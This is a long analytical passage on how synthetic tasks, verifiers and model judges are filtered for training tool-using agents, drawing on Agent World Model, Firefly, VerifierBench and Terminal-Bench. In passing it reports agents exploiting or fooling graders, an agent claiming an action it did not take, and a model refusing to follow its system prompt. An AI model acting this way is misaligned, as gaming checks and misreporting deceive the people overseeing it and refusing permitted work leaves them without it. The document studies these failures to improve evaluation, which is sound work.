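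Much stronger models also repeat their mistakes when the wording changes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering its options or translating it, with three variants of each kind. For each kind of change, they scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1, and 60% of the wrong answers had a score of at least 0.8. Of these high-agreement errors in the paraphrase test, 68.5% were the same wrong answer for every wording.

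Keeping only answers with a score of at least 0.8 would still lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Zhang and colleagues found 3.5 times as many consistent errors shared by both models as they would expect if the models failed independently. Some overlap is unsurprising, because difficult questions are difficult for both models. The study also measures errors on exam questions more than ambiguity. A separate model wrote the variants, and a model that paraphrases its own question seems at least as likely to keep its interpretation of it.

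### Cross-checking tool calls

*Tool-R0* applies a similar check to tool use. One copy of a model, the generator, writes a request, descriptions of the available tools and the expected calls. Another copy, the solver, attempts each task several times, and the system keeps tasks on which the solver's calls consistently match the expected ones. *Tool-R0* gives no numerical threshold for consistency. This check, removing duplicates and balancing difficulty together reduce 10,000 candidates to 2,000 in each round of training.

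The tools exist only as descriptions, so the system compares the calls and not their effects. A solver counts as disagreeing if it picks a different tool from the one in the expected call, even if both would do the job. The generator also earns a reward when every value in the expected call appears in the request. This discourages hidden identifiers, like the account ID missing from the thermostat task, but also useful tasks in which the agent must look up a value with another tool.

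Another part of the generator's reward, for difficulty, works against the cross-check. This reward is highest when two to six of eight attempts match the expected call, and zero when none do. A request with two equally likely readings falls in that range about 93% of the time, so the generator can get the full difficulty reward by writing unclear requests. The solver also rates how well the request fits the expected call, which should help, but it may share the generator's reading. The cross-check can remove some of these tasks later, but it can't be very strict because the training set is supposed to include hard tasks, which also produce mixed results.

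The full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.3%. (The paper lists 47.8%, which doesn't match the average of the five scores.) Removing the difficulty reward lowered the score by 4.3 points, but none of the reported comparisons removes the cross-check.

### Requiring three identical queries

Databases allow a stricter comparison, because a request becomes a query in a formal language, usually SQL. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, generated business questions for a car company's database. A model wrote three SQL queries independently for each question, and the system kept the question only if all three were completely consistent. The system then ran the query and discarded it if it failed, returned nothing or broke a business rule. People checked a sample of the rest. A model trained on this data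 and on harder variants scored 91.48% on the researchers' own benchmark, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the result doesn't show how much the three-query rule contributed.

Tian and colleagues apply the rule before running anything, so it appears to compare the text of the queries. Queries written differently can still do the same thing. If a question is clear but the model uses two equivalent forms of the query equally often, all three queries match only 25% of the time. If a question is ambiguous but the model picks the same reading and form 95% of the time, all three match 86% of the time. The model also receives the same definitions of business terms for all three queries, so an error in a definition would affect all of them.

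Comparing results avoids the problem of equivalent forms but creates others.

| What the filter compares | Harmless differences it may reject | Important differences it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the queries or calls | Equivalent forms, or independent calls in another order | None between the queries, but all may share a wrong reading |
| Returned rows | Row order, column names or rounding | Queries that coincide on this database |
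| Final database state | Timestamps and newly created ID numbers | Programs that coincide on this database, or a wrong reply to the user |

It is also possible to compare structure and results together. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, generated optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. A model solves each problem in ten different roles, each time writing a mathematical formulation and code. If n(X) is the number of roles that agree with a response on feature X, the response's score is

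S = √n(value) + √n(direction) + √n(binary) + √n(integer)

The features are the optimal value, whether the problem maximizes or minimizes, and how many binary and integer variables it has. The reference answer comes from the response with the highest score.

An answer with fewer votes can therefore win. Suppose all ten roles maximize the objective, and six get 100 while four get 120. If none of the six matches any other role on either variable count, each scores about 7.6. If the four match each other on both counts, each scores about 9.2, so 120 becomes the reference. This scoring guards against formulations that reach the same number by chance, but it also penalizes correct formulations that use different variables.

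### Two queries that agree until the data change

Tian and colleagues give "top customers" as an example of a vague request, since it could refer to revenue or to the number of orders. Consider the question "Who was our top customer in May?" and these queries:

```sql
-- By amount spent
SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE placed LIKE '05-%'
GROUP BY customer ORDER BY SUM(price) DESC LIMIT 1;

-- By number of orders
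SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE placed LIKE '05-%'
GROUP BY customer ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Suppose the shop has two customers, and the second database differs from the first only in the price of Ben's order.

| | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's May orders | $40, $70, $25 | $40, $70, $25 |
| Ben's May orders | $60 | $160 |
| Top customer by amount spent | Ana | Ben |
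| Top customer by number of orders | Ana | Ana |

A filter that compares returned rows would count the two queries as agreeing on the first database, and Ana would become the reference answer. Their results on the second database show that the queries answer different questions. Neither query is faulty, so the remedy is to rewrite the request.

The same method works for changes to a database. Suppose the request is "Cancel my pending orders", and one program cancels every order marked pending while another cancels every order not marked delivered. With the three orders from the first section, both programs cancel only order 103 and leave identical databases. If the database also contains an order that has shipped but not arrived, the second program cancels that too. The comparison shows that the programs differ, but someone still has to read the request to decide which is right, or whether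 both are defensible.

Random changes to the data may not be enough. Customers who order often also tend to spend more, so the two queries about top customers would return the same answer on many databases. If a random database separated them one time in five, ten databases would still fail to separate them about 11% of the time. Changing a value that only one query uses, such as the price of Ben's order, is more efficient. The new data must also follow the shop's rules, because a difference that appears only in an impossible database doesn't matter.

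Testing a query on another database takes almost no compute, but recorded calls with fixed identifiers, such as `return_order(102)`, are harder to reuse. The agent has to attempt the task again on each database unless it writes a program that looks up the identifier. SynthAPI and ProgAgent already pair each instruction with several databases, so they could run each instruction's competing programs on all of its databases and flag the instruction if the results differ.

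## Agent World Model and Firefly: using a model as judge

When votes don't show why attempts at a task gave different results, finding out requires reading the instruction, which a language model can do cheaply. Wang and colleagues used a model judge to grade attempts in Agent World Model, their set of 1,000 generated environments. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to filter tasks before training, and then had people check its decisions.

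### Writing the tasks before the environment

Most of the systems described so far begin with tools or data and look for tasks that fit them. Agent World Model begins with the tasks. GPT-5 builds everything in this order:

1. Starting from 100 popular websites, it invents 1,000 scenarios, such as a music streaming service or a vet's booking system.
2. It writes ten tasks for each scenario. Each is a single sentence that should contain all the information an agent needs.
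3. It designs a database with the tables that these tasks require.
4. It fills the database with the records that the tasks mention or depend on.
5. It specifies the smallest set of tools that could carry out the tasks, and then writes the code for them.
6. For each task, it writes code that collects evidence about the outcome of an attempt.

If a task is "Cancel my order for a desk lamp", the database gets a table of orders with a status column, the data includes an order for a desk lamp, and the tools include one for cancelling orders. Every task should therefore be feasible by design, but there is no reference solution to prove it. The automatic test checks only that the server starts, responds and lists its tools, so a cancellation tool that crashed on every call would pass.

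Because GPT-5 writes each task before the data exists, the description also may not identify exactly one record. For example, the data could contain two orders for desk lamps. Some tasks may become impossible over time. One asks the agent to return an item ordered "within the last 6 months", which can't be done once the order in the saved database is older than that.

### Low cost and tolerated errors

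The pipeline costs $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment. If the cost given for the verification code is per task, the total is 77 cents per environment. In both cases, each task costs less than ten cents.

The low cost comes partly from accepting imperfect results. When a component fails to run, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and applies the same limit to the statements that insert the data. If a component still exceeds its limit after the last retry, the pipeline uses the best version. The average database has 129 records, so about a dozen could be missing, and the task is impossible if one of them is the order for the desk lamp.

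Wang and colleagues had two models look for defects in 100 of the environments.

| | GPT-5.1 as auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 2.70 |
| Tasks blocked by a bug | 14.0% | 11.5% |

Most environments have bugs, but the bugs block few tasks because many affect only unusual uses of a tool. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. The prompt probably caused many of these, because it forbids error handling and any validation beyond data types. For comparison, the same two auditors judged that bugs blocked about half of the tasks in EnvScaler.

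These rates are rough because the auditors had different standards. GPT-5.1's average score for the completeness of the tools was 3.65 on a five-point scale, and Claude's was 4.98.

### What a 62.6% completion rate shows

With a limit of 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks and ran out of steps on 13.7%. GPT-5.1 completed only 36.1%, partly because it sometimes refused to follow the system prompt. The results by difficulty imply that just over two thirds of the tasks were completed by at least one of the two models.

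There is some evidence that an agent can reach an acceptable result on those tasks. Wang and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but the blocked tasks alone could make up around 40% of those that neither model completed. Claude also did slightly worse on tasks that need one to three tool calls (68.4%) than on those that need four to six (71.8%). Shorter tasks should be easier, so some of them are probably broken. The grouping may also be misleading. Without reference solutions, the researchers presumably counted the calls in actual attempts, and an attempt that stopped early on an error would make its task look short.

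A later project on computer use, *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), provides more evidence of this kind. It tested its tasks with 24 combinations of models and agent software, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This rules out tasks that no agent could pass but, like DeepSeek's hundred attempts, it doesn't rule out tasks with lenient checks.

### Code collects the evidence and a model decides

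In the original Agent World Model, the code written for each task doesn't return a verdict. It compares the databases before and after the attempt and reports what it finds. For the request "Return my latest order" from the first section, a short version could be:

```python
def collect_evidence(before, after):
    return {
        "changed_orders": [i for i in after if after[i] != before[i]],
        "order_101_status": after[101]["status"],
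    }
```

GPT-5 also writes success and failure criteria in plain English, such as "Order 101 should have the status 'return requested'." After the attempt, GPT-5 acts as the judge. It receives the task, the agent's steps, the criteria, the code and the code's output, and chooses one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The steps succeeded and the database confirms it | 1 |
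| Partially completed | The agent made progress but didn't finish | 0.1 |
| Agent error | The agent made a mistake, such as using invalid arguments | 0 |
| Environment error | A server or tool failure blocked the agent | 0 |

The prompt warns the judge that the evidence may be missing or wrong and tells it not to rely on it fully.

Separating environment errors from agent errors helps find broken tools, but both verdicts give the same reward. If an environment error blocks an agent while other attempts in the group succeed, Group Relative Policy Optimization makes the blocked agent's behaviour less likely, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Leaving such attempts out of the group would avoid this.

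The 0.1 reward for partial completion can also have a disproportionately large effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues used groups of 16. If one attempt gets 0.1 and the other 15 get 0, its A_i is about 3.9, the same as if it had received 1. On a blocked task, training can therefore reinforce a partial attempt as strongly as it would reinforce the only success on a hard task.

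### Judge only, code only and both together

Wang and colleagues trained models with three kinds of grading. Judge-only grading used the agent's steps but no database evidence. Code-only grading checked the database and the final answer, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows scores on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and on τ²-bench, for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

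| Grading in training | BFCL, 4B | BFCL, 8B | BFCL, 14B | τ², 4B | τ², 8B | τ², 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 15.8% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Judge only | 51.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% | 15.7% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Code only | 55.7% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 14.9% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| Both | 64.5% | 65.9% | 70.2% | 22.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

Combined grading gave the best score in every column. On a third benchmark, MCP-Universe, it was best for two model sizes and tied with judge-only grading for the smallest. The other two methods sometimes lowered the model's score below its level before training, as with the largest model on τ²-bench.

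The paper describes judge-only grading as the weakest, but it beat code-only grading in six of the nine comparisons. The experiment gives much stronger evidence for combining the two than for choosing one over the other. That evidence is still limited, because the paper reports no variation between training runs and the code-only version also differed by giving no partial credit.

Three examples in the paper's appendix show how the code and the judge are meant to work together. In one, the agent looks up the bids on an item, and the code and the judge agree that its summary is right. In another, a failed call leads the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it instead of to the original. Each later call succeeds, so a judge given only the steps could easily accept the result, but the database evidence shows that the original event hasn't changed.

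The remaining example is less convincing. An agent tries to create a routine, a tool error occurs, and the database doesn't change. A strict code check would fail the attempt, but the judge classifies it, based on the agent's steps, as a success that needed no change. If the routine didn't already exist, the judge accepted a failure. If it did, doing nothing would have left the same database, so SynthAPI's first condition would have removed the task.

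The judge's accuracy is unknown because Wang and colleagues tested only whether models repeat their verdicts. Three models each judged 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times on 90.8% of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0% and the open model Qwen3.5 on 76.3%. Wang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the grading captures real task completion, but a judge that always applied the same mistaken criterion would also be consistent. The test didn't include GPT-5, the judge used in training.

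When researchers checked model judges and code against human labels, the judges did worse. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hard-coded verifier agreed with the human labels on 113 of 120 computer-use tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. The judge had to infer much of the result from a partial view of the screen, whereas the code read the application's state. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies the defects that judges miss in customer transactions. It cites earlier research in which GPT-4 and Claude detected few of the errors in model responses, and repeated judging didn't help.

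### True outputs and unclear questions

Firefly takes its answers from real software. Lu and colleagues found about 3,000 servers in a public registry and kept 240, which provide 993 tools. They left out servers that require a login or keep state between calls, so the tasks involve retrieving information, not changing records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the tools on the live servers, and the pipeline recorded the outputs. Claude then wrote questions from them, much as Agent-World writes requests from calls it has already executed.

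This guarantees that the tools once returned the recorded data. Lu and colleagues argue that it also guarantees correct answers by construction, but many answers require a further step. One task asks which of amazon.com and netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart the registrations were. The expected answer is amazon.com, 1994, 1997 and 3. The lookup tool returned the registration records, but the model calculated the 3. For domains registered in December 1994 and January 1997, subtracting the years would also give 3, although the registrations would be only two years and one month apart. Both answers would be defensible, and we couldn't tell from the true outputs which one was intended.

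A model judge then examined each task together with its calls. It rejected the task if it failed any of five criteria:

- **Verifiability:** the answer can be checked objectively.
- **Well-specifiedness:** there is exactly one correct answer.
- **Interpretability:** the outputs are readable and not just opaque identifiers.
- **Realism:** the task scores at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Difficulty:** the stated difficulty matches the complexity of the calls.

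Firefly's judge kept 5,144 of 9,275 candidates, or 55%. The dataset cost about $47,000, or roughly $9 per kept task, around a hundred times the cost of a task in Agent World Model.

### What people found in the judge's decisions

Lu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 tasks that the judge had passed and 50 that it had rejected. They shuffled the tasks, and the human annotators didn't know which group each came from. The annotators decided whether the instruction and the tool descriptions were enough to construct the calls, whether exactly one answer was defensible, and whether a tool output supported every field of the recorded answer.

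The last column of this table combines the audit's rates with the total numbers of passed and rejected tasks.

| Criterion | Met by passed tasks | Met by rejected tasks | Estimated share of faulty candidates that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction | 84% | 64% | 64% |
| One defensible answer | 82% | 66% | 60% |
| Correct recorded answer | 80% | 72% | 53% |
| All three | 78% | 38% | 69% |

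The judge clearly did better than chance. By these estimates, about 60% of the candidates were sound before filtering and 78% afterwards. But the judge rejected 45% of all candidates, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 45% of the faulty ones. It removed only 60% of the tasks with more than one defensible answer, although one of its criteria addresses exactly this fault. For wrong answers, the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance, which makes sense because none of the five criteria covers whether the recorded answer is right.

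The filter also rejected about 28% of the sound candidates, though some of those may have been unrealistic or had the wrong difficulty label. All these figures are approximate. With 50 tasks, the 78% has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%, and Lu and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed.

Faulty tasks can't explain all of the failures on Firefly's test set. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 57% of the 200 test tasks at least once in 16 attempts, although 96.5% of the tasks in the dataset are rated easy or medium. If 22% are faulty and none of those can be solved, another 21% still went unsolved. One possible reason is the simulator that replaces the live servers. It replays a recorded output if the agent's call is identical to a recorded one, and otherwise usually has a model decide what to return. In evaluations of the small model that Lu and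 colleagues trained, the simulator returned an error for 34.7% of calls because its model judged them too different from any recorded call. Some of those calls may have been valid ways to find the answer.

A model also grades the answers when they don't match the reference exactly. To see whether the trained model had adapted to one judge, Lu and colleagues replaced the model that served as both judge and simulator. Scores fell by about one point on average with a larger model from the same family and rose by 4.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement during training remained with both replacements, so it doesn't depend on a single judge. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written the tasks, so the higher scores could reflect better judgment, a better simulator or an interpretation of the questions shared by the judge and the task writer.

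### Verifiers written without a known solution

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes the evidence code without any solution to test it on. VerifierBench measures how well agents write verifiers under similar conditions. Yin and colleagues gave an agent an existing task's instruction and environment and asked it to write a verifier. They then ran the verifier on 1,566 correct and 3,427 incorrect hidden solutions. The correct solutions included alternative routes to the same result, and the incorrect ones included near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

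| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Correct solutions accepted, mean of 19 models | Incorrect solutions rejected, mean of 19 models | Accepted and rejected by GPT-6 Astra's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% and 90.2% |
| Interactions or final state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 31.0% and 98.1% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% and 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but its state verifiers rejected more than two thirds of the correct solutions. State verifiers are the category closest to Agent World Model's tasks, so this result may help explain why grading with code alone did poorly there. The comparison isn't exact, because a state verifier in VerifierBench receives a record of the agent's actions and may have to replay them, while Agent World Model's code receives both databases.

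Testing each verifier on one correct solution would easily detect most of the errors. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, 75 of 222 rejected every solution they were given, and these 75 accounted for 551 of the 587 wrongly rejected solutions. On the remaining tasks, the verifiers accepted about 96% of correct solutions. A pipeline that requires a reference solution to pass would therefore catch most of the over-strict verifiers, although it can also favour lenient ones, as the Self-Challenging experiments showed.

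The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but their tests often had the same gaps as the verifiers. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with conditions the task didn't justify. In half of them, the agent had tried only solutions the condition happened to allow, and in the other half, no correct solution had passed the agent's tests. In one retail task, the verifier had to recognise an order with three office items: a keyboard, headphones and an office chair. Its list of office words left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. More reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score and made its state verifiers slightly worse.

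The software around the model also affects how good its verifiers are. Zhang and colleagues had the same model, GLM-5.2, write verifiers for τ²-bench in seven agent programs. Agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding their own instructions, which include a list of exactly what evidence the verifier will receive, raised one program's score from 0.56 to 0.79.

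### Reading the instruction with the answer in view

The main advantage of a judge over repeated solving is that it can check directly whether an instruction such as "Return my latest order" identifies a single order, whereas a solver has to choose one. How well this works depends on what else the judge is given. Firefly's judge received each question together with the calls behind its answer, so it didn't have the fresh context that Sick and colleagues gave their solver. It might do better if it first received only the request, the tools and the data, listed every result that would satisfy the request, and then compared the list with the reference.

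Failed attempts can also point to other readings of a task. In *LegoEnv* (2026), an agent diagnoses tasks using the request, the verifier, the reference solution and eight failed attempts. Its prompt includes a warning that a reference solution that runs may contain constants the solver can't learn from the task. The agent then decides whether the fault lies in the verifier, the task and its environment, or the solver, and repairs only the smallest broken part.

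A judge that grades attempts can accept results that no one anticipated when writing the code. One of Agent World Model's tasks asks for a playlist of 30 songs that suit a "chill" mood, based on the user's listening history. Code can count the songs, but many different playlists would be reasonable, so choosing one as the reference would be arbitrary.

This flexibility is less helpful when the judge and the task writer tend to interpret wording the same way. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes the task, the evidence code and the criteria, and then gives the verdict. If it interprets "my latest order" as order 101, it writes criteria that name order 101, and then uses them to grade an agent that returns order 102. The judge may still accept the return because both orders have the same date. But if it does so in only some attempts, the same action gets a reward of 1 in some and 0 in others.

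Zhang and colleagues limit the room for interpretation by ranking the evidence. The verifier judges a requirement by comparing the databases before and after the agent's run whenever that comparison can settle it, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. The verifier uses the agent's messages and tool calls only for requirements that the databases can't show, such as asking the customer to confirm before a refund. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the verifier has to declare it unchecked.

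## Terminal-Bench and general-agent: telling hard tasks from broken ones

Reading the instruction takes judgment, so many developers also select tasks by how often a solver passes them. A low pass rate is ambiguous, because a solver can fail a task either because the task is hard or because it is broken. The company Prime Intellect built its general-agent task set around pass rates. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has unusually good records of why some tasks have a pass rate of zero.

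### Why training favours middling pass rates

Group Relative Policy Optimization learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If each of G attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
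| 1% or 99% | 8% |

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how much computing time this wastes. Before training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B either failed all eight attempts or passed all eight on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the model. Koyluoglu proves a formula for the sum of the absolute values of A_i in a group. For a group with one pass in eight, this sum is about two thirds of what it is for a group with four.

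Middling tasks have a drawback, however. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the algorithm concentrates its updates on tasks the model already partly solves, so easy tasks improve faster than hard ones. Difficulty also changes during training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the questions went from uniform results to mixed ones. A task that the model fails on every attempt now may therefore become useful later, if it isn't broken.

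### Raising the difficulty in tiers

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes two agents. One, the synthesiser, runs on GLM-5.1 and invents a database, tools, an easy instruction, a verifier and a reference solution, which is a fixed list of tool calls. The verifier and reference solution must meet the same two conditions as in SynthAPI. The synthesiser then extends the task through four harder tiers, for example by adding records, conditions, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes.

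At each tier, the solver (GPT-5-mini) attempts the task 20 times. If its pass rate falls outside the target band, the synthesiser changes the task and tries again. This produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

| Tier | Target band | GPT-5-mini, average | GLM-5.1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| t1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% |
| t2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% |
| t3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
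| t4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% |

Prime Intellect writes that GPT-5-mini's pass rates fall within the bands by design, but the averages for the three hardest tiers are above them. This may be because 20 attempts give a noisy estimate. A task with a true pass rate of 70% has a 23% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%, so a synthesiser that keeps retrying will sometimes get such a result. Because each tier starts from an easier one, these errors would mostly make tasks look harder than they are, and new measurements would give higher averages.

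The lowest band also includes zero, so a task that no agent can pass may qualify if its reference solution works. SkillsMP's *synthesize-task*, a third-party copy of the synthesiser's instructions, warns about dates that omit the year. If a user asks for a booking on "May 15" and the reference solution enters 15 May 2026, a solver with older training data assumes 2025 and fails, even if it does everything else correctly. The missing year explained about 30% of one group of tasks that GLM-5.1 never passed.

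Ambiguous tasks can fall into any of the bands. In one t2 task, a spa customer asks for a facial, a manicure and "a gentle massage, nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 passes 66% of the time. In nearly all its failures, it books a medium-pressure massage known for gentle, flowing motions, while the verifier requires light pressure. Prime Intellect concludes that the model relies on general knowledge instead of the database. But medium pressure is arguably "nothing too hard", so some of these failures may be false negatives. The instruction also sets the customer's budget at $200, while Prime Intellect's description of the task puts it at $195. If the verifier uses the lower figure, an agent that spends $198 fails despite following the instruction.

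The next tier of the same task looks even more suspicious, because GLM-5.1, the stronger solver overall, passes only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5-mini. Reflection discarded science questions that showed this pattern. Applying the same test to general-agent would take little extra compute, because Prime Intellect has already collected more than 200,000 attempts by GLM-5.1.

Repairs can introduce faults too. SkillsMP's *cleanup-tasks*, a copy of the repair instructions, recommends raising the budget in the database when the reference solution overspends. Unless the task instruction changes as well, the verifier will accept purchases that the customer ruled out.

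### What eight failures show

Suppose 10% of 1,000 tasks are broken and never pass. Of the 900 valid tasks, 80% have a pass rate of 50% and 20% have a pass rate of 10%. A solver attempts each task eight times.

| Kind of task | Number | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected number with no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Valid, 50% pass rate | 720 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Valid, 10% pass rate | 180 | 43% | 77 |

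About 180 tasks fail every attempt, and 55% of them are broken. In general, if b is the share of broken tasks and w_i is the share of valid tasks with pass rate p_i, the probability that a task is broken after n failures is

b / (b + (1 − b) · Σ w_i (1 − p_i)^n)

Discarding all 180 tasks would remove every broken one, but also 43% of the hard ones.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that broken tasks never pass and that we know the mix of difficulties. The result depends heavily on the solver:

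| Solver | Pass rates on the two kinds of valid task | Broken share of tasks with no pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% and 1% | 17% |
| Original | 50% and 10% | 55% |
| Stronger | 90% and 40% | 97% |

More attempts by the original solver also help, raising the broken share to 94% after 32 attempts. But this works only if the solver has some chance of solving every valid task. If it can never solve half of the hard tasks, the share is 43% after eight attempts and never exceeds 53%, however many more it makes. Only a more capable solver, or one with different tools, would separate those tasks from the broken ones.

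The share of broken tasks also varies widely between sources. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a project to clean up public task sets, kept a task only if the reference fix passed the tests and the unedited program failed them. These checks and related filters removed 1.2% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, 2.5% in SWE-Lego, 14.8% in Scale-SWE and 52.5% in Multi-SWE. If the example used these percentages as its shares of broken tasks, a task with no pass would have a 12% chance of being broken in R2E-Gym and a 93% chance in Multi-SWE.

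These are only illustrations, since some of the removed tasks passed without any edits, so not every attempt at them would fail. The checks also do not remove tests that reject correct alternative fixes, as the audit of SWE-Gym showed.

### The 125 tasks that no agent passed

In Terminal-Bench, agents work on a computer through its command line, and community contributors propose the tasks. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the records behind version 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, including about 33 ordinary attempts per task. On 125 tasks, no ordinary attempt passed.

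The records also contain three kinds of control run:

- A reference run executes the author's solution, which should pass.
- An empty run submits no work, which should fail.
- An adversarial run asks an agent to pass by any available means, which tests whether the grader can be fooled.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined these runs with logs and review discussions, and gave each of the 125 tasks the first label in this table that applied:

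| Label | Condition | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's solution fails | 14 |
| Limited by infrastructure | Infrastructure problems cause at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploiting the grader | Saved evidence, independent of the score, shows that the work defeats the check | 4 |
| Credible unsolved task | At least one reference run exists, and all of them pass | 78 |
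| Uncertified solvability | Everything else | 21 |

Two tasks have a pass rate of zero. In one, a credible task, all 33 ordinary attempts failed, and the typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output. In the other, which was limited by infrastructure, all 18 attempts ended before the agent could do any substantial work.

The first three labels cover 26 tasks, or 21% of those with no pass. If all the uncertified tasks were also faulty, the share would be 38%. The true share could be even higher, because none of the control runs tests whether the instruction contains everything the verifier requires. The evidence for solvability is also thin for 53 of the 78 credible tasks, which have only one recorded reference run each.

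Updates to Terminal-Bench show that such faults can survive careful review. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that eight tasks in version 2.0 allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench released 74 tasks after expert review and reference, agent and adversarial runs. In version 4.0, it fixed 19 unreliable or misspecified tasks.

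Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 rejected submissions to the benchmark. A language model assigned each one a main reason for rejection based on the review discussion. Many of the tasks also had recorded attempts.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Verifier tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Broken or unpredictable environment | 18% |
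| Grader open to exploitation | 41% |
| Not difficult enough | 64% |

The average for ambiguous tasks falls within general-agent's hardest band, and DeepSeek's pass@100 filter would keep many of them.

The number of output tokens in a successful attempt might distinguish tasks further. The shortest pass on a rarely solved task typically used 24,829 output tokens, compared with 12,388 on a task that agents solved more often. Part of this gap may be a statistical effect, because a task with more passes has more chances to record a short one. The measure also doesn't apply to the 125 tasks with no passes.

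### When only a hint leads to success

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generates terminal tasks and filters them by comparing attempts with and without a hint. Each task's hint is hidden and lists key steps and the expected intermediate results. One agent writes the tests and another, which can see the hint, writes the solution, but neither sees the other's work. A separate agent attempts the task without the hint. The system keeps the task only if this attempt fails and the attempt with the hint succeeds. The tests must also fail before the solution runs and pass afterwards. The full pipeline keeps 33.6% of candidates.

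A success with the hint shows that the environment works and that some solution passes the tests. The failure without the hint may mean that the task is hard, or that the instruction omits necessary information that the hint supplies. If a test requires a report field called `archived_successfully`, as in the example from *SETA*, a hint that names the field turns failure into success, but the task is still flawed.

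The filter can even increase the share of incomplete instructions. Suppose that 45% of candidates are easy, 45% are hard and 10% omit a necessary detail, with these invented pass rates:

| Candidate | Without hint | With hint | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and complete | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Hard and complete | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| Incomplete, with the missing detail in the hint | 10% | 95% | 86% |

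Incomplete tasks would then make up 21% of those kept, about twice their original share. The hinted attempts also become training examples, so the model could learn to produce details it had no way of knowing.

Hua and colleagues reduce this risk by checking instructions for clarity before they build the environment. In a test with 1,000 tasks, a model trained on the full pipeline's data scored 26.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and removing these checks lowered the score to 23.3%. They didn't test removing the hint comparison.

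Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment in which agents receive progressively more information while everything else stays the same. They think a task may be missing context if an agent succeeds after a small hint, and may be harder if the agent succeeds only after substantial guidance. But a hint's content matters more than its size, since one sentence can contain the key idea for a difficult proof or just the name of a field. Giving hints about the method separately from facts about what the user wants would be more informative. If an agent needs a fact that it can't get from the instruction, the tools or the user, the task is incomplete.

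### Predicting the pass rate

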